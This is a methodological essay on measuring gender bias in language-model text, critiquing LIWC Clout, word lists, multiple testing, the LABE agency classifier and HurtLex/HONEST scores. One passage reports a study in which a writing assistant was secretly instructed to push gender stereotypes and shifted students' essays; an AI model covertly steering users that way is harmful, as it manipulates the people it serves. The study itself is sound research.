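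ChatGPT's letters for Mary contained more agentic language than its letters for James, although the early career prompt used for both had produced less of it for the 100 women's names than for the 100 men's names. A result for one pair of names may not hold for other names, even with an identical prompt.

The communal result was more consistent. Kaplan and colleagues count more "communal or doubt-raising language" for women with four of the six prompts, but a difference in either Communal or Avoid was enough for a prompt to be included, which made it easier to qualify. Communal language alone was more common for women with three prompts.

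### Pronouns inside Clout

The most consistent result was for Clout, a LIWC summary measure, which was higher for women's names with five of the six prompts. The differences were large. LIWC's help page describes Clout as the relative status, confidence or leadership that people display when they write or talk, and traces it to studies of people interacting. In a recommendation letter, it would therefore describe the referee. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the higher scores may reflect a paternalistic tone towards women.

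There is a more mundane possibility. Clout has no word list of its own, and Kaplan and colleagues give the formula that combines it from other categories:

Clout = we-words + you-words + social words − I-words − swear words − negations − differentiation words

LIWC then converts the result to a percentile from 1 to 99. The social words include social referents, which are words for other people. Kaplan and colleagues give "family" and "friend" as examples, but LIWC-22, the edition they used, also counts "he" and "she". In a letter about one candidate, these pronouns will far outnumber words for friends and relatives.

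Every additional "she" or "her" therefore raises the scores for personal pronouns, social referents and Clout. It also tends to lower the score for analytical language, because LIWC's formula for that score subtracts pronouns. If ChatGPT repeated men's names more often and used pronouns more often for women, all four scores could differ between men's and women's letters even if the letters treated the candidates the same way.

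The excerpts that Kaplan and colleagues print to illustrate the bias differ in just this way. The one for Abigail has "her" six times in 53 words (11.3%), while the one for Nicholas has "he" or "his" four times in 64 words (6.3%). The researchers picked these excerpts for their content, so they may not be typical. The results for whole prompts are better evidence, and there too the four scores tended to move together:

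| Award in the prompt | Personal pronouns | Social referents | Clout | Analytical language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early career | more | more | higher | lower |
| Biological scientist | more | more | higher | lower |
| Kind colleague | more | more | higher | no clear difference |
| Hardworking and compassionate colleague | fewer | fewer | no clear difference | higher |

Only five differences appeared in the same direction with both career awards. Four are in this table, and the fifth was Curiosity. With the last award, letters for women had fewer pronouns, and the differences in social referents and analytical language also reversed. The difference in Clout didn't reverse, probably because letters for women still had more words for social behaviour, which also count as social words.

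Pronouns may not explain all the differences between women's and men's letters. Both research prompts produced higher Clout and more social referents for women, but only one produced more personal pronouns. Both also produced fewer negations in women's letters, which would also raise Clout.

Kaplan and colleagues released all their letters, so anyone could test the explanation by removing "he", "she" and their other forms from the social words and recalculating Clout. The Clout algorithm is proprietary, but according to LIWC, users can compute the summary measures from the research articles behind them.

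### Thirty tests, twice

In *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation*, Mao, Glenn and colleagues (2026) ran a similar analysis on GPT-5 in October 2025. They wrote 30 prompts about applicants for training in orthopaedic surgery, each describing a different relationship between applicant and referee. Each prompt had otherwise identical versions for Hannah and Eric. Sixteen days later, they repeated the experiment with the name Alex in both versions, so that only the pronouns differed.

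They scored the letters with LIWC and with four of the lists that Kaplan and colleagues had made. Two categories, for male and female words, served as controls and differed as expected. That left 30 tests in each experiment. Three had a p-value below 0.05 in the first experiment and one in the second. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there is no real difference.)

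| Share of words | Eric | Hannah | p | Alex (he) | Alex (she) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal pronouns | 9.82% | 10.48% | 0.005 | 9.84% | 9.86% | 0.917 |
| Auxiliary verbs | 4.17% | 4.67% | 0.045 | 4.35% | 4.32% | 0.899 |
| Communication | 0.59% | 0.80% | 0.047 | 0.71% | 0.70% | 0.929 |
| Prosocial | 2.83% | 2.81% | 0.917 | 2.79% | 3.27% | 0.003 |

None of the differences appeared in both experiments. Chance alone would produce an average of 1.5 significant results in 30 tests. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 79%, and the chance of at least three would be 19%.

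Kaplan and colleagues had allowed for this with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the results that a study declares significant. A researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and chooses an acceptable share q, usually 5%. With m tests, the researcher then finds the highest rank k for which

p₍k₎ ≤ (k / m) · q

and accepts the k smallest p-values as significant. With 30 tests, the smallest p-value has to be at most 0.0017, the second smallest at most 0.0033, and so on. The smallest values in the two experiments with GPT-5 were 0.005 and 0.003, and the next smallest were 0.045 and 0.124. None survives the correction.

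Mao and colleagues report no correction and conclude that ChatGPT's letters contain "nuanced and systematic" gender differences. The evidence that the differences are systematic is poor. They suggest that a gendered name with pronouns may have given the model a stronger signal than pronouns alone, which would explain why the first experiment produced more differences. If so, the letters for Alex, where only the pronouns indicated gender, should show weaker versions of the same differences, but the prosocial difference appeared only in those letters.

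They also argue that both experiments show ChatGPT describing women in more interpersonal terms, since one found more communication words and the other more prosocial words. LIWC counts both as social behaviour, and the letters barely differed in that broader category, which made up 6.23% of the words for Eric and 6.27% for Hannah, and 6.42% and 6.69% for the two versions of Alex.

GPT-5 may still have been biased despite the lack of significant results, because with 30 pairs the study could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more. It should have detected a difference in Clout as large as the one in the older letters, though. Kaplan and colleagues describe that effect as consistently strong, which on their scale means more than 0.6 standard deviations. In the newer letters, Clout averaged 74.4 for Eric and 74.9 for Hannah.

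The control categories help explain why Hannah's letters contained more pronouns but did not differ in Clout. In these letters, the categories must consist almost entirely of "he", "she" and their other forms, and they account for only half of the gap in pronouns, 0.33 of 0.66 percentage points. Most of the rest is probably "I" and "my", because the referee writes in the first person. I-words lower Clout, while "he" and "she" raise it, so the two halves of the gap have opposite effects on the score.

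Even the three results of the first experiment may not be independent. A sentence such as "I have seen her lead the team" adds two pronouns and an auxiliary verb. If GPT-5 used such sentences slightly more often for Hannah, that alone could produce two of the three differences.

### Overlap by design and overlap by accident

Some of the overlap comes from LIWC's nested categories. Social behaviour, for example, contains the prosocial, polite, moralising and communication categories. Kaplan and colleagues left out the broadest social category because they were already testing its parts, but they kept social behaviour and four of its subcategories. They acknowledge that such variables are likely to rise and fall together.

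Placing a narrow category inside a broad one does no harm as long as readers know about it. For the last award, letters for women contained more emotion words and more positive emotion words. Both differences almost certainly come from the same words, since nearly all the letters had the highest possible score for positive tone. A researcher can report whichever category suits the question and mention the other only if it adds information.

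The merged lists also repeat results. Agentic language differed with four prompts, and each time the merged Agentic and Include category differed in the same direction. The same happened with communal language and its merged category for three prompts. Merging two lists can be useful when each has too few matches to show a trend, but counting the merged list as a further finding makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

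Accidental overlap occurs when people build lists separately and later use them together. Mao and colleagues give "accomplished" as an example under three categories, Achievement, Include and Positive tone, though probably no one meant "an accomplished surgeon" to count as three pieces of evidence. "Confident" is in both Agentic and Include.

The averages in the same study show how often this happens. LIWC's drives category combines affiliation, achievement and power. In the letters for Eric, those three categories add up to 10.31% of all words, but drives covers only 9.57%. At least 0.74 percentage points are therefore repeat counts, or about two matches in a 300-word letter.

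The nine lists for Kelly and Joseph have accidental overlaps too. "Analy\*" counts as both Ability and Masculine, "lead" as both Leadership and Masculine, and "execut\*" as both Leadership and Professional. "Child" is on both the Feminine and Personal lists, so one mention of a candidate's child makes a letter look more stereotyped in two ways.

### The correlation that shared words create

It is possible to calculate how closely two scores will agree just because their lists overlap. Let S be the number of words in a letter that count towards both categories, U the number that count only towards the first, and V the number that count only towards the second. The two scores are

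A = S + U and B = S + V

Suppose that S, U and V vary independently from letter to letter. The variance of each score is then the sum of the variances of its parts. The covariance of the two scores, which measures how far they vary together, is just Var(S), because S is the only part they have in common. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

Corr(A, B) = Var(S) / √((Var S + Var U)(Var S + Var V))

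Counts of rare words often roughly follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. If a letter contains on average two words that belong to both categories, one that belongs only to the first and one that belongs only to the second, and these three counts are independent, the correlation between the category scores is 2 / √(3 · 3), or 0.67. The scores in this example agree quite well only because the categories share words.

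For Agentic and Masculine, U is almost zero because "daring" is the only agentic entry that isn't also masculine. With one shared word per letter and two that are only masculine, the correlation would be 1 / √3, or 0.58.

This makes false positives come in groups. Suppose neither category really differs between women and men, but one category produces a significant result by chance. The other would also be significant 5% of the time if the two tests were independent, but about 30% of the time with a correlation of 0.67.

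A real difference in one word can also show up in several categories. If "confident" occurs once in every second letter for men and in none for women, the men's averages for the Agentic and Masculine categories both rise by 0.5 words per letter. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure won't remove either result, nor should it, because the difference is real, but both results come from the same difference.

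In real letters, the parts are seldom fully independent. A gushing letter may contain more praise of every kind, which would raise the correlation further. The formula is still a useful baseline. A researcher who finds a correlation of 0.67 between two categories can use it to check how much of that correlation the shared words would produce alone.

### When the prompt supplies the words

A letter for an award usually names the award. The excerpt about Abigail ends by calling her a deserving candidate for the "Early Career Award", and "award" is one of LIWC's reward words. ChatGPT took the word from the prompt, so it is weak evidence of how the model evaluates her.

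The "hardworking and compassionate colleague of the year award" causes more trouble because "hardworking" is on the Avoid list and "compassionate" is on the Communal list. Each time a letter gives the award's full name, it gains one match for Avoid, one for Communal, one for Reward and two for the merged Communal and Avoid category.

As with the stock phrases discussed earlier, this creates a difference only if ChatGPT names the award more often in one group's letters, but even a small imbalance could matter. If 300-word letters name the award three times on average for women and 2.5 times for men, the Communal score is 0.17 percentage points higher for women. Communal words made up only about 0.9% of the text in the GPT-5 letters for Hannah and Eric, so a difference of that size would be about a fifth of the score.

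The results for this award fit the explanation, since Communal, Avoid, the merged category and Reward were all higher for women. The results for the biological scientist award fit less well. "Outstanding" is on the Include list, and "achievement" is presumably on LIWC's achievement list. Both categories were higher for women, which could be explained by women's letters naming the award more often, but that would also have raised Reward, which did not clearly differ. Repetition also doesn't obviously explain why women received more agentic language with both awards.

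A researcher could search the released letters for the award names to see how much repetition matters, and then replace each full name with a neutral placeholder before counting. Deleting every "compassionate" would go too far, because a letter may also call the candidate compassionate outside the award name.

Replacing the name still leaves indirect effects. A model asked to recommend someone for a compassion award will write about compassion in words that weren't in the prompt. If it does so more for women, that may well be bias. Kaplan and colleagues chose these prompts to bring out such differences, and the score would show them more clearly without the words copied from the prompt.

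### One category per word, and two alternatives

The simplest way to prevent double counting is to give each word only one category. The lexicon documented with *MABPD*, the biased-news detector mentioned earlier, comes close, with only two terms appearing in more than one of its 26 categories. The program also uses only one lexicon term per sentence, the one with the highest bias score. "Gravely dangerous" scores 0.85 and "dangerous" 0.50, so a sentence with the longer phrase gives one match instead of two.

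This rule depends on scores that the developers assigned without independent raters. The exact values matter little. When the developers removed the scores and ran the lexicon on 1,173 news texts that contained at least one of its terms, 90.7% of the selected matches stayed the same.

Even with a tidy list, the results can have problems. The program adds terms from its own code that have no category, and the developers warn against treating the 26 categories as a division of the whole vocabulary. The program also matches substrings, so even a term with only one category can produce false matches. If a sentence contains biased terms from two categories, the program keeps only one. That may be enough to decide whether a sentence is biased, but it would distort a comparison of how often each category occurs.

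For recommendation letters, assigning every word to one category would also force arbitrary choices. "Accomplished" reasonably belongs on both the achievement and positive tone lists, and removing it from either would make that list a less accurate measure of its category.

Reporting shared words separately avoids this choice. The Agentic and Masculine lists for Kelly and Joseph would become three groups: nine shared entries, 30 that are only on the Masculine list, and "daring", which is only on the Agentic list. This shows that the Agentic score adds almost nothing to the Masculine one. But five Communal entries, such as "help" and "caring", are not on the Feminine list. If those five were also more common in letters for women, they would be further evidence of a stereotype. Separating shared words in LIWC would mean reporting "he" and "she" on their own, then social referents and Clout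 without them.

A third option is to test all the categories jointly with a permutation test, which would suit the paired letters for Hannah and Eric. A program randomly swaps the two names in some of the 30 pairs, recalculates all 30 test statistics and records the largest absolute value, repeating this 10,000 times. If the largest absolute value in the real data exceeds 95% of the recorded ones, at least one category differs by more than chance would explain. The letters themselves don't change, so overlapping categories stay as closely correlated as they were, and the test automatically accounts for that correlation.

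Joint testing cannot show which words produce a real difference. If ChatGPT does use "she" more often than "he", personal pronouns, social referents and Clout could all show significant differences, and a researcher would still have to separate the shared words to find out that all three reflect the same result.

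## String matching tested on labelled sentences

Most of the errors described so far have been words that a list counts wrongly or counts twice, but a list can also miss the relevant wording altogether. Yixin Wan, who led the study of letters for Kelly and Joseph, later tested for this with Kai-Wei Chang in *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?* (2024, revised 2025). They report that word lists classified 46.65% of test sentences correctly. The published scores show that the program gave every sentence the same answer, so this figure is only the share of sentences for which that answer was correct.

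### How the test sentences came about

Wan and Chang took sentences from Wikipedia biographies and had ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) rewrite each one twice, once in an agentic style and once in a communal one. The prompt defined agentic as more achievement-oriented and communal as more social or service-oriented. In its example, the agentic person is "in charge of people and projects", while the communal one is "a part of various financial teams".

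Two native English speakers then labelled each rewritten sentence as agentic, communal or neutral. The majority decided the final label, with ChatGPT's intended style as the third vote, and a further annotator settled the few cases where all three differed. After Wan and Chang removed ambiguous sentences, 3,724 remained. They call this collection the Language Agency Classification (LAC) dataset. They set aside 373 sentences for the final test, 199 agentic and 174 communal, and compared several methods on them:

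| Method | Correct, of 373 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Word lists | 174 | 46.65% |
| Sentiment classifier | 195 | 52.28% |
| Agency classifier from the Kelly and Joseph study | 248 | 66.49% |
| New agency classifier | 342 | 91.69% |

Wan and Chang trained the new classifier, a version of the small language model BERT, on 2,979 other sentences from the same dataset.

### The same answer 373 times

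The word lists classified 174 sentences correctly. A program that always answered "communal" would get the same number right, because the test contains 174 communal sentences.

That could be a coincidence, but Wan and Chang also report F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. If every answer is "communal", precision for the communal class is 174/373 = 0.4665 and recall is 1, so

F1 (communal) = 2 · 0.4665 · 1 / (0.4665 + 1) = 0.6362

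F1 for the agentic class is 0, because the program finds no agentic sentences. The macro F1 is the plain average of the two classes' F1 scores, 0.3181. The weighted F1 weights each class by its size, which gives 0.6362 · 174/373 = 0.2968. Both match the reported values, 31.81 and 29.68 on a scale of 100, to the last digit. If the program had labelled two sentences agentic, one correctly and one incorrectly, its accuracy would still be 46.65%, but the macro F1 would be 32.24.

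The sentiment classifier did little better. Its scores are consistent with labelling 335 of the 373 sentences agentic, presumably because it treated positive sentences as agentic and nearly all the sentences were positive. That total comprises 178 of the 199 agentic sentences (89%) and 157 of the 174 communal ones (90%), so its labels were almost unrelated to whether a sentence was agentic. Labelling every sentence agentic would have given an accuracy of 53.35%, slightly higher than the classifier's.

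A row showing the scores for always giving the same answer would have made all this obvious. The word lists in the test came from *To Prefer or to Choose?* (Stahl, Spliethöver and Wachsmuth, 2022), which includes such a row for its own classifiers. Those classifiers sorted verbs into positive, neutral and negative agency. Always answering "positive" earned an F1 of 0.875 for the positive class, compared with 0.841 for the trained model. But it scored zero for the other two classes, so its macro F1 was 0.292, compared with 0.507 for the model.

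### Why no sentence came out as agentic

Wan and Chang do not explain how their program turned matches into a label. It most likely counted the words from each list, labelled a sentence "agentic" only if the agentic words outnumbered the communal ones, and otherwise labelled it "communal". A sentence with no matches would then be labelled communal. Their illustration supports this explanation. It shows a sentence about a man who has run marathons and one about a woman who loves teaching dance, and neither contains a match from the lists.

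Even so, it is strange that the agentic list never had the most matches in 199 sentences that ChatGPT had written to sound agentic. One possible cause is verb tense. Stahl and colleagues worked from a lexicon of about 2,000 verbs. According to the University of Washington's *Power and Agency in films*, crowd workers rated how much agency each verb gives the person who performs it. Biographies are mostly in the past tense, so if the lists contain only present-tense forms, such as "chooses" and "leads", and the program requires an exact match, it would miss "chose" and "led".

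The same scores could also come from far too many matches instead of too few. If the program matched substrings and the communal list had a few very short entries, nearly every sentence could contain more communal matches than agentic ones. The illustration makes this explanation less likely, and the code that Wan and Chang released should settle the question.

The lists may also measure something different from what the annotators labelled. Stahl and colleagues define agency as how active a person seems, so low agency means passivity rather than warmth. Volunteering at a shelter is active, but the annotators would probably label it communal because they were looking for service-oriented descriptions. If the "communal" list consists of verbs with low agency, it would miss such a sentence even with perfect matching.

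Whatever the cause, recall for agentic sentences was zero under this scoring rule. Recall for communal sentences was 100%, but only because the program labelled every sentence communal. The test therefore gives good reason to distrust a null result from these lists, such as the finding that résumés for women and men contained equally agentic language. It provides almost no evidence about false positives, because the program never labelled a sentence agentic and probably found no communal words in the 199 sentences it wrongly labelled communal.

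### Allowing "no match" as an answer

A fairer test would let the lists give no answer. Suppose they produced these results on the same 373 sentences:

| | Truly agentic | Truly communal |
|---|---|---|
| More agentic words | 30 | 4 |
| More communal words | 8 | 18 |
| No match or a tie | 161 | 152 |

The lists classify 60 sentences, 48 of them correctly, so their precision is 80%. They detect only 15% of the agentic sentences and 10% of the communal ones. Such lists might still be useful for analysing many thousands of sentences, provided that they miss the same share in each group.

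If the program must label every sentence and calls the other 313 communal, it gets 200 of the 373 right, or 54%. That accuracy looks no better than chance, and it doesn't show that the program's precision is good and its recall is poor.

The test would also need neutral sentences. Many of the false matches in the recommendation letters came from text that does not describe the candidate's character, such as "I can confidently say" or a closing request to contact the author. The LAC sentences contain almost no such text. Wan and Chang dropped the first two sentences and the last one of each biography because these rarely describe the person, had ChatGPT rewrite the rest to be closer to one style or the other, and removed the ambiguous results.

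In the example above, 30 of the 34 sentences with more agentic words are truly agentic, a precision of 88%. Suppose the researchers add 400 neutral sentences and the agentic list matches one in ten of them. Precision falls to 30 out of 74, or 41%, although the list and the original sentences have not changed.

### What the new classifier learned

The trained classifier's 91.69% is much better than the score from always giving the same answer. The dataset is also sensibly designed, because each biography sentence appears in both styles, which gives the classifier little opportunity to learn that sentences about men are agentic and sentences about women are communal.

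But ChatGPT wrote both the training and test sentences, with the same prompt. If ChatGPT tends to use certain words whenever someone asks for an agentic version, the classifier can score well by learning those words, which may be less common in other text. The annotators' agreement, which Wan and Chang report as a Fleiss' kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement, is also less reassuring than it looks, because they calculated it for the finished dataset, without the ambiguous sentences, and counted ChatGPT's intended style as one of the three raters.

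The classifier from the Kelly and Joseph study was right about 90% of the time on biographies like those it had learned from, but only 66.49% of the time on the LAC sentences, which are also ChatGPT's rewritings of biographies. Its F1 scores imply that it recognised 171 of the 199 agentic sentences but only 77 of the 174 communal ones. These counts assume that two columns are swapped in its row of the results, since micro F1 must equal accuracy in a test like this one. With recall of 0.86 and specificity of 0.44, the factor Se + Sp − 1 is 0.30. If the classifier had these same error rates on letters for both men and women, the true gap in agentic language would be about three times the gap it measured.

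The new classifier has no neutral class either, so it must label every sentence agentic or communal. Wan and Chang print a ChatGPT review of a professor, Carmen, in which the classifier labels four of nine sentences agentic. The last three sentences recommend Carmen, encourage the reader to take a class and promise that the reader "will not be disappointed". None describes Carmen as assertive or warm, but they make up a third of the score.

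This may explain an odd result with human text. In student reviews from the website RateMyProfessors, the classifier labelled about 79% of sentences agentic. In a sample of reviews written by the model Mistral, it labelled 36% to 48% agentic, depending on the professor's race and gender. Some of this difference is probably real, because models often praise professors as approachable. But students also write about exams and grades, and the classifier has to give those sentences one of its labels too.

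Wan and Chang built the classifier for LABE (Language Agency Bias Evaluation), a benchmark of 5,400 prompts for biographies, professor reviews and reference letters about men and women from four racial groups. For each generated text, they subtracted the percentage of communal sentences from the percentage of agentic ones. In biographies, this score was higher for men by 8.49 points with ChatGPT, 8.51 with Llama 3 and 10.87 with Mistral. Since the classifier labels every sentence as one or the other, a gap of 8.49 points means about four more agentic sentences per hundred in men's biographies than in women's.

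Wan and Chang conclude that language models are more gender-biased than human writers. For biographies, only Mistral had a larger gap than the 10.12 points in the human-written texts. The reference letters used for comparison also came from a language model, because Wan and Chang found no public collection of human-written letters.

LABE's final score is the variance of the groups' averages, and this score can change a lot with the choice of prompts. Mistral's gender score for professor reviews was 36.61 with all 600 prompts and 0.05 with a random sample of 96. Wan and Chang used samples of this size to test ways of reducing bias, so those results are much less certain than the main ones.

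### Student essays scored by the same classifier

Other researchers now rely on the classifier for text written by people. In *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) studied whether a biased writing assistant affects what students write. They gave 123 university students a short biography of a recent graduate and asked for a career plan of at least 200 words. Each of the four biographies had a male and a female version that differed only in name and pronouns. Some students worked without AI, some had a neutral assistant, and some had one secretly instructed to treat men as ambitious and women as supportive, and to suggest stereotyped jobs.

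The main measure was the share of an essay's sentences that the classifier labelled agentic:

| Condition | Essays about men | Essays about women |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 75.0% | 63.2% |
| Neutral assistant | 67.6% | 64.4% |
| Biased assistant | 72.3% | 48.1% |

The gap was largest with the biased assistant, at about 24 percentage points, and nearly all the change was in essays about women. Hossain and colleagues cite the classifier's accuracy of 91.69% but report no check of its labels on student essays. They also used the classifier to confirm that the biographies were balanced between agentic and communal content, though experts from a social science department reviewed the biographies too.

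Classifier error is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Students were assigned to the conditions at random, and a classifier that reacted to "he" and "she" should have found a gap in every condition. Hossain and colleagues also had the assistant write 800 essays by itself with the neutral instructions. The classifier labelled 61.0% of sentences agentic in the essays about men and 59.1% in the essays about women, so pronouns alone seem to make little difference to its labels.

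The gap of about 12 points without AI is less certain. It amounts to roughly one sentence in a ten-sentence essay, and each of the two groups had only 20 essays. The p-value was 0.045, and Hossain and colleagues advise caution.

Their second measure does not use the classifier. They recorded which job each student recommended and counted it as stereotyped if, according to American employment statistics, over 60% of its workers are the same gender as the graduate in the biography. Students recommended a stereotyped job in 30 of the 42 essays written with the biased assistant (71%), compared with 18 of 40 without AI (45%) and 16 of 41 with the neutral assistant (39%). The conclusion that the assistant influenced the students therefore holds even if the classifier is poor.

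However, the two measures are related. The biased assistant led to 70% of essays about women recommending a job done mostly by women, compared with 15% for the neutral assistant. An essay that recommends counselling will naturally mention helping people, and the classifier learned to label service-oriented sentences communal. The lower agency score may therefore come largely from the choice of job rather than a weaker description of the woman's abilities. Comparing essays that recommend the same job to a man and to a woman would help separate these effects, but it would take many more than 123 essays.

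## Offensive-word lists across languages: HONEST and HurtLex

A classifier like the one for agency must be trained on thousands of labelled sentences, which few languages have. A word list is easier to extend to other languages because software can translate it. The offensive-word list HurtLex now exists in more than 50 languages, and researchers use it to compare how often language models generate offensive words about women and men.

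### Templates and the top K completions

Nozza, Bianchi and Hovy (2021), in *HONEST*, wrote 15 unfinished sentences such as "X dreams of being a ___". In place of X they put 28 terms for people, such as "woman" and "boys", half of them female and half male. This gave 420 sentences in each of six languages. A model such as BERT, which predicts missing words, then supplies its K most probable words for each blank. The HONEST score is the share of these words that appear in HurtLex:

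HONEST = Σ_t Σ_c h(c) / (|T| · K)

Here |T| is the number of sentences. The inner sum runs over the K completions c of sentence t, and h(c) is 1 if HurtLex contains c and 0 if it doesn't. Four sentences with the top five completions for each give 20 completions. If two of them are in HurtLex, the score is 2 / 20 = 0.10.

The formula ignores how probable each completion is, so the twentieth counts as much as the first. The choice of K can therefore change which model looks worse. One version of the French model CamemBERT scored 18.57% with K = 1 and 7.07% with K = 20, while the Italian model GilBERTo scored 7.14% and 8.68%. With K = 1, the score can also depend on very few words. The smaller English BERT model's score of 1.19% comes from 5 completions out of 420.

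GPT-2 continues a sentence instead of filling a gap, so it may add several words, and the completion counts as a match if any of them is in HurtLex. On average, 6.2% of its completions matched a given category, compared with 3.1% for the BERT-type models. Nozza and colleagues attribute the difference to the longer completions. Two words would be enough to explain it, because if each has a 3.1% chance of matching, the chance that at least one matches is 1 − 0.969², or 6.1%.

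These models are long outdated, but later studies have reused the method. The clearest difference was in words about prostitution, which made up about 9% of completions for women and 1.4% for men. General derogatory words were more common for men (12.3% compared with 9.2%), partly because the Italian list contains "buffone" and "cretino" (clown and moron) but not the feminine forms "buffona" and "cretina". The omission makes the total an underestimate, which Nozza and colleagues argue is its only effect. It also distorts the comparison, because a model that insulted women and men equally would get a higher score for men.

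### How HurtLex turned Italian insults into other languages

Bassignana, Basile and Patti began HurtLex with more than 1,000 Italian words that the linguist Tullio De Mauro had collected for a parliamentary committee on intolerance and hatred. De Mauro sorted them into 17 categories. Some, such as ethnic slurs, consist mostly of insults, while others, such as animals, plants and occupations, contain many words that are harmless unless applied to a person.

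To translate the list, Bassignana and colleagues looked up every sense of each word in BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary organised by meaning. They labelled the senses by hand and discarded those with no link to an insult. The Italian word "finocchio" can refer to a Rome metro station, the vegetable fennel or, offensively, a gay man. They discarded the station sense but kept the vegetable sense, because the insult uses the word for the vegetable.

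They then produced two versions in 53 languages. The conservative version contains translations of offensive senses only. The inclusive version adds words with negative connotations, such as "criminal", and words that people use metaphorically as insults. By design, it therefore includes ordinary words that have an insulting second sense. But a metaphor may not carry over into another language. For example, the vegetable sense of the Italian "finocchio" becomes "fennel", which is not an insult in English.

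Two of the experts who labelled the senses gave the same label to 61% of the items. Of their disagreements, 43% (about one in six of all items) were about whether a sense was harmless or a metaphorical insult, which decides whether its translation gets into the inclusive version.

The conservative version of HurtLex has ordinary words too. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) filtered out very common words before using it, including the English "people" and its Spanish equivalent, "gente". HurtLex also lists "can", which matched every refusal in the study of Americans and North Koreans.

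### What native speakers found

Martinková, Stańczak and Augenstein (2023), in *Measuring Gender Bias in West Slavic Language Models*, asked a native speaker to check the Czech version. The speaker accepted 2,231 of 3,015 entries (74%) as correct Czech words, but was not checking whether they were offensive. For Polish and Slovak, the researchers looked the entries up in WordNet, a database of words grouped by meaning, and found 41% of the Polish entries and 29% of the Slovak ones. These figures are probably too low, because WordNet leaves out a lot of slang.

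Stamou, Alexiou and colleagues (2022), in *Cleansing and expanding the HURTLEX(EL) with a multidimensional categorization of offensive words*, examined which entries in the Greek list are offensive. From the original 3,114 entries, they removed 384 foreign words, about 194 meaningless phrases such as "pudding head", and harmless words such as "mozzarella". Four annotators then judged the rest. The four agreed that 737 entries were offensive, less than a quarter of the original list, and 289 of those are offensive only in certain contexts.

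The Bulgarian version had similar problems. Osenova (2024), in *On a Hurtlex resource for Bulgarian*, found that it included "apple parquet", "with the exception of", "normal", "celebration" and "entrepreneur". Removing errors and repeated forms left 1,370 of the original 2,865 entries, of which Osenova had marked 817 as clearly offensive.

The mistranslation "apple parquet" will never match anything, so it doesn't directly affect the score, although the list may lack the insult it was meant to translate. "Entrepreneur" is worse, because one of the HONEST templates is "X works as ___". With the original Bulgarian list, a model that suggested a woman might work as an entrepreneur would get a higher score for hurtful language.

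Stamou and colleagues removed 298 inflected forms of words that were already on the Greek list. That makes sense for a dictionary, but a program that requires exact matches will miss those forms unless it lemmatises the text first.

### Identical templates, different lists

An HONEST score is a measured rate, so the error formula from the first section applies to it. Suppose that models in two languages both produce a hurtful completion 5% of the time. The list for language A matches 80% of the hurtful completions and 1% of the harmless ones. The list for language B matches 60% of the hurtful completions and 6% of the harmless ones.

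Language A: 0.80 · 0.05 + 0.01 · 0.95 = 4.95%

Language B: 0.60 · 0.05 + 0.06 · 0.95 = 8.70%

The model in language B looks almost twice as hurtful, although both behave identically and the templates are exact translations of each other.

Martinková and colleagues nevertheless compare scores across languages. They translated 750 templates from *Measuring Harmful Representations in Scandinavian Language Models* (Touileb and Nozza, 2022) and concluded that West Slavic models do up to twice as badly as Scandinavian ones. Their highest score was 0.132, for a Czech model, compared with 0.0495 for the worst Scandinavian model. The Czech figure covers only sentences about men and uses K = 10, while the Scandinavian one covers both genders and uses K = 1. Some of the gap may be real, but nobody can tell how much without the error rates of the Czech and Danish lists.

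A low score can also mean that a model barely works. SwedishBERT2 and DanishRoBERTa scored zero with K = 1, but Touileb and Nozza found that the models' completions were mostly nonsense, such as punctuation marks.

Touileb and Nozza suggest that culture explains why their results differ from those for other languages. Words about homosexuality made up 0.37% of the Scandinavian completions, compared with 1.14% in the original HONEST study, and the four Norwegian models produced none. But the Norwegian count would also be zero if the list lacked the right words. Touileb and Nozza report that the Norwegian HurtLex contains wrong and ambiguous words and lacks terms specific to Scandinavian culture.

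Comparing women with men in a single language is safer, because the same list scores both, but it can still be unclear what the score measures. In Czech and Slovak, sentences about men generally scored higher, which Martinková and colleagues attribute to completions about violence, death and sickness. The Czech model's suggestions for "My son is ___" included "murderer" and "sick". Calling someone's son sick is not an insult, though a model that associates men with danger and illness may well be biased.

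### A second measure for whole sentences

A sentence can be hurtful without containing an offensive word, so Touileb and Nozza also ran the completed sentences through the toxicity classifier Perspective. Because Perspective did not support Danish or Norwegian, they machine-translated the sentences into English. They tested this step on Swedish, which Perspective did support, and for one model 96.84% of sentences got the same result before and after translation. Most of the rest were translated correctly but classified differently. Perspective classified "the women worked as slaves" as toxic in English but not in Swedish, so its scores are not fully comparable across languages either.

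HurtLex and Perspective give different results for gender. According to HurtLex, five of the nine models produced more offensive words for women and four produced more for men, mostly by small margins. According to Perspective, all nine produced more toxic sentences about women.

| Model | HurtLex, women | HurtLex, men | Perspective, women | Perspective, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NB-BERT_Large (Norwegian) | 2.54% | 3.12% | 3.07% | 0.57% |
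| DanishBERT | 5.47% | 4.16% | 3.23% | 0.74% |
| DanishRoBERTa | 0.14% | 0.20% | 1.88% | 0.45% |

Perspective was probably reacting in part to the words of the templates, which the researchers had written, so its results don't establish that the list missed a bias in the models. In the last row, DanishRoBERTa mostly returned nonsense, yet Perspective still found four times as many toxic sentences about women as about men. Running Perspective on the templates with the blanks left empty would show how much of the gap comes from the models.

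### Identity words

Sabadin and colleagues tested the conservative version of HurtLex and four machine-learning systems on sentences in eleven languages. About 140 sentences per language expressed hatred of a group without using slurs, profanity or explicit insults. Another 882 to 973 were harmless but resembled hate speech, for example by quoting a hateful remark to object to it. Native speakers wrote or checked all the sentences.

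The researchers report balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity. Guessing at random scores 0.5, and so does always giving the same answer. HurtLex scored between 0.43 and 0.53.

| Language | Harmless sentences flagged | Hateful sentences missed | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52.7% | 60.7% | 0.43 |
| Mandarin | 41.5% | 54.3% | 0.52 |
| French | 21.1% | 73.6% | 0.53 |
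| Arabic | 4.3% | 100% | 0.48 |
| Hindi (in Latin script) | 0% | 100% | 0.50 |

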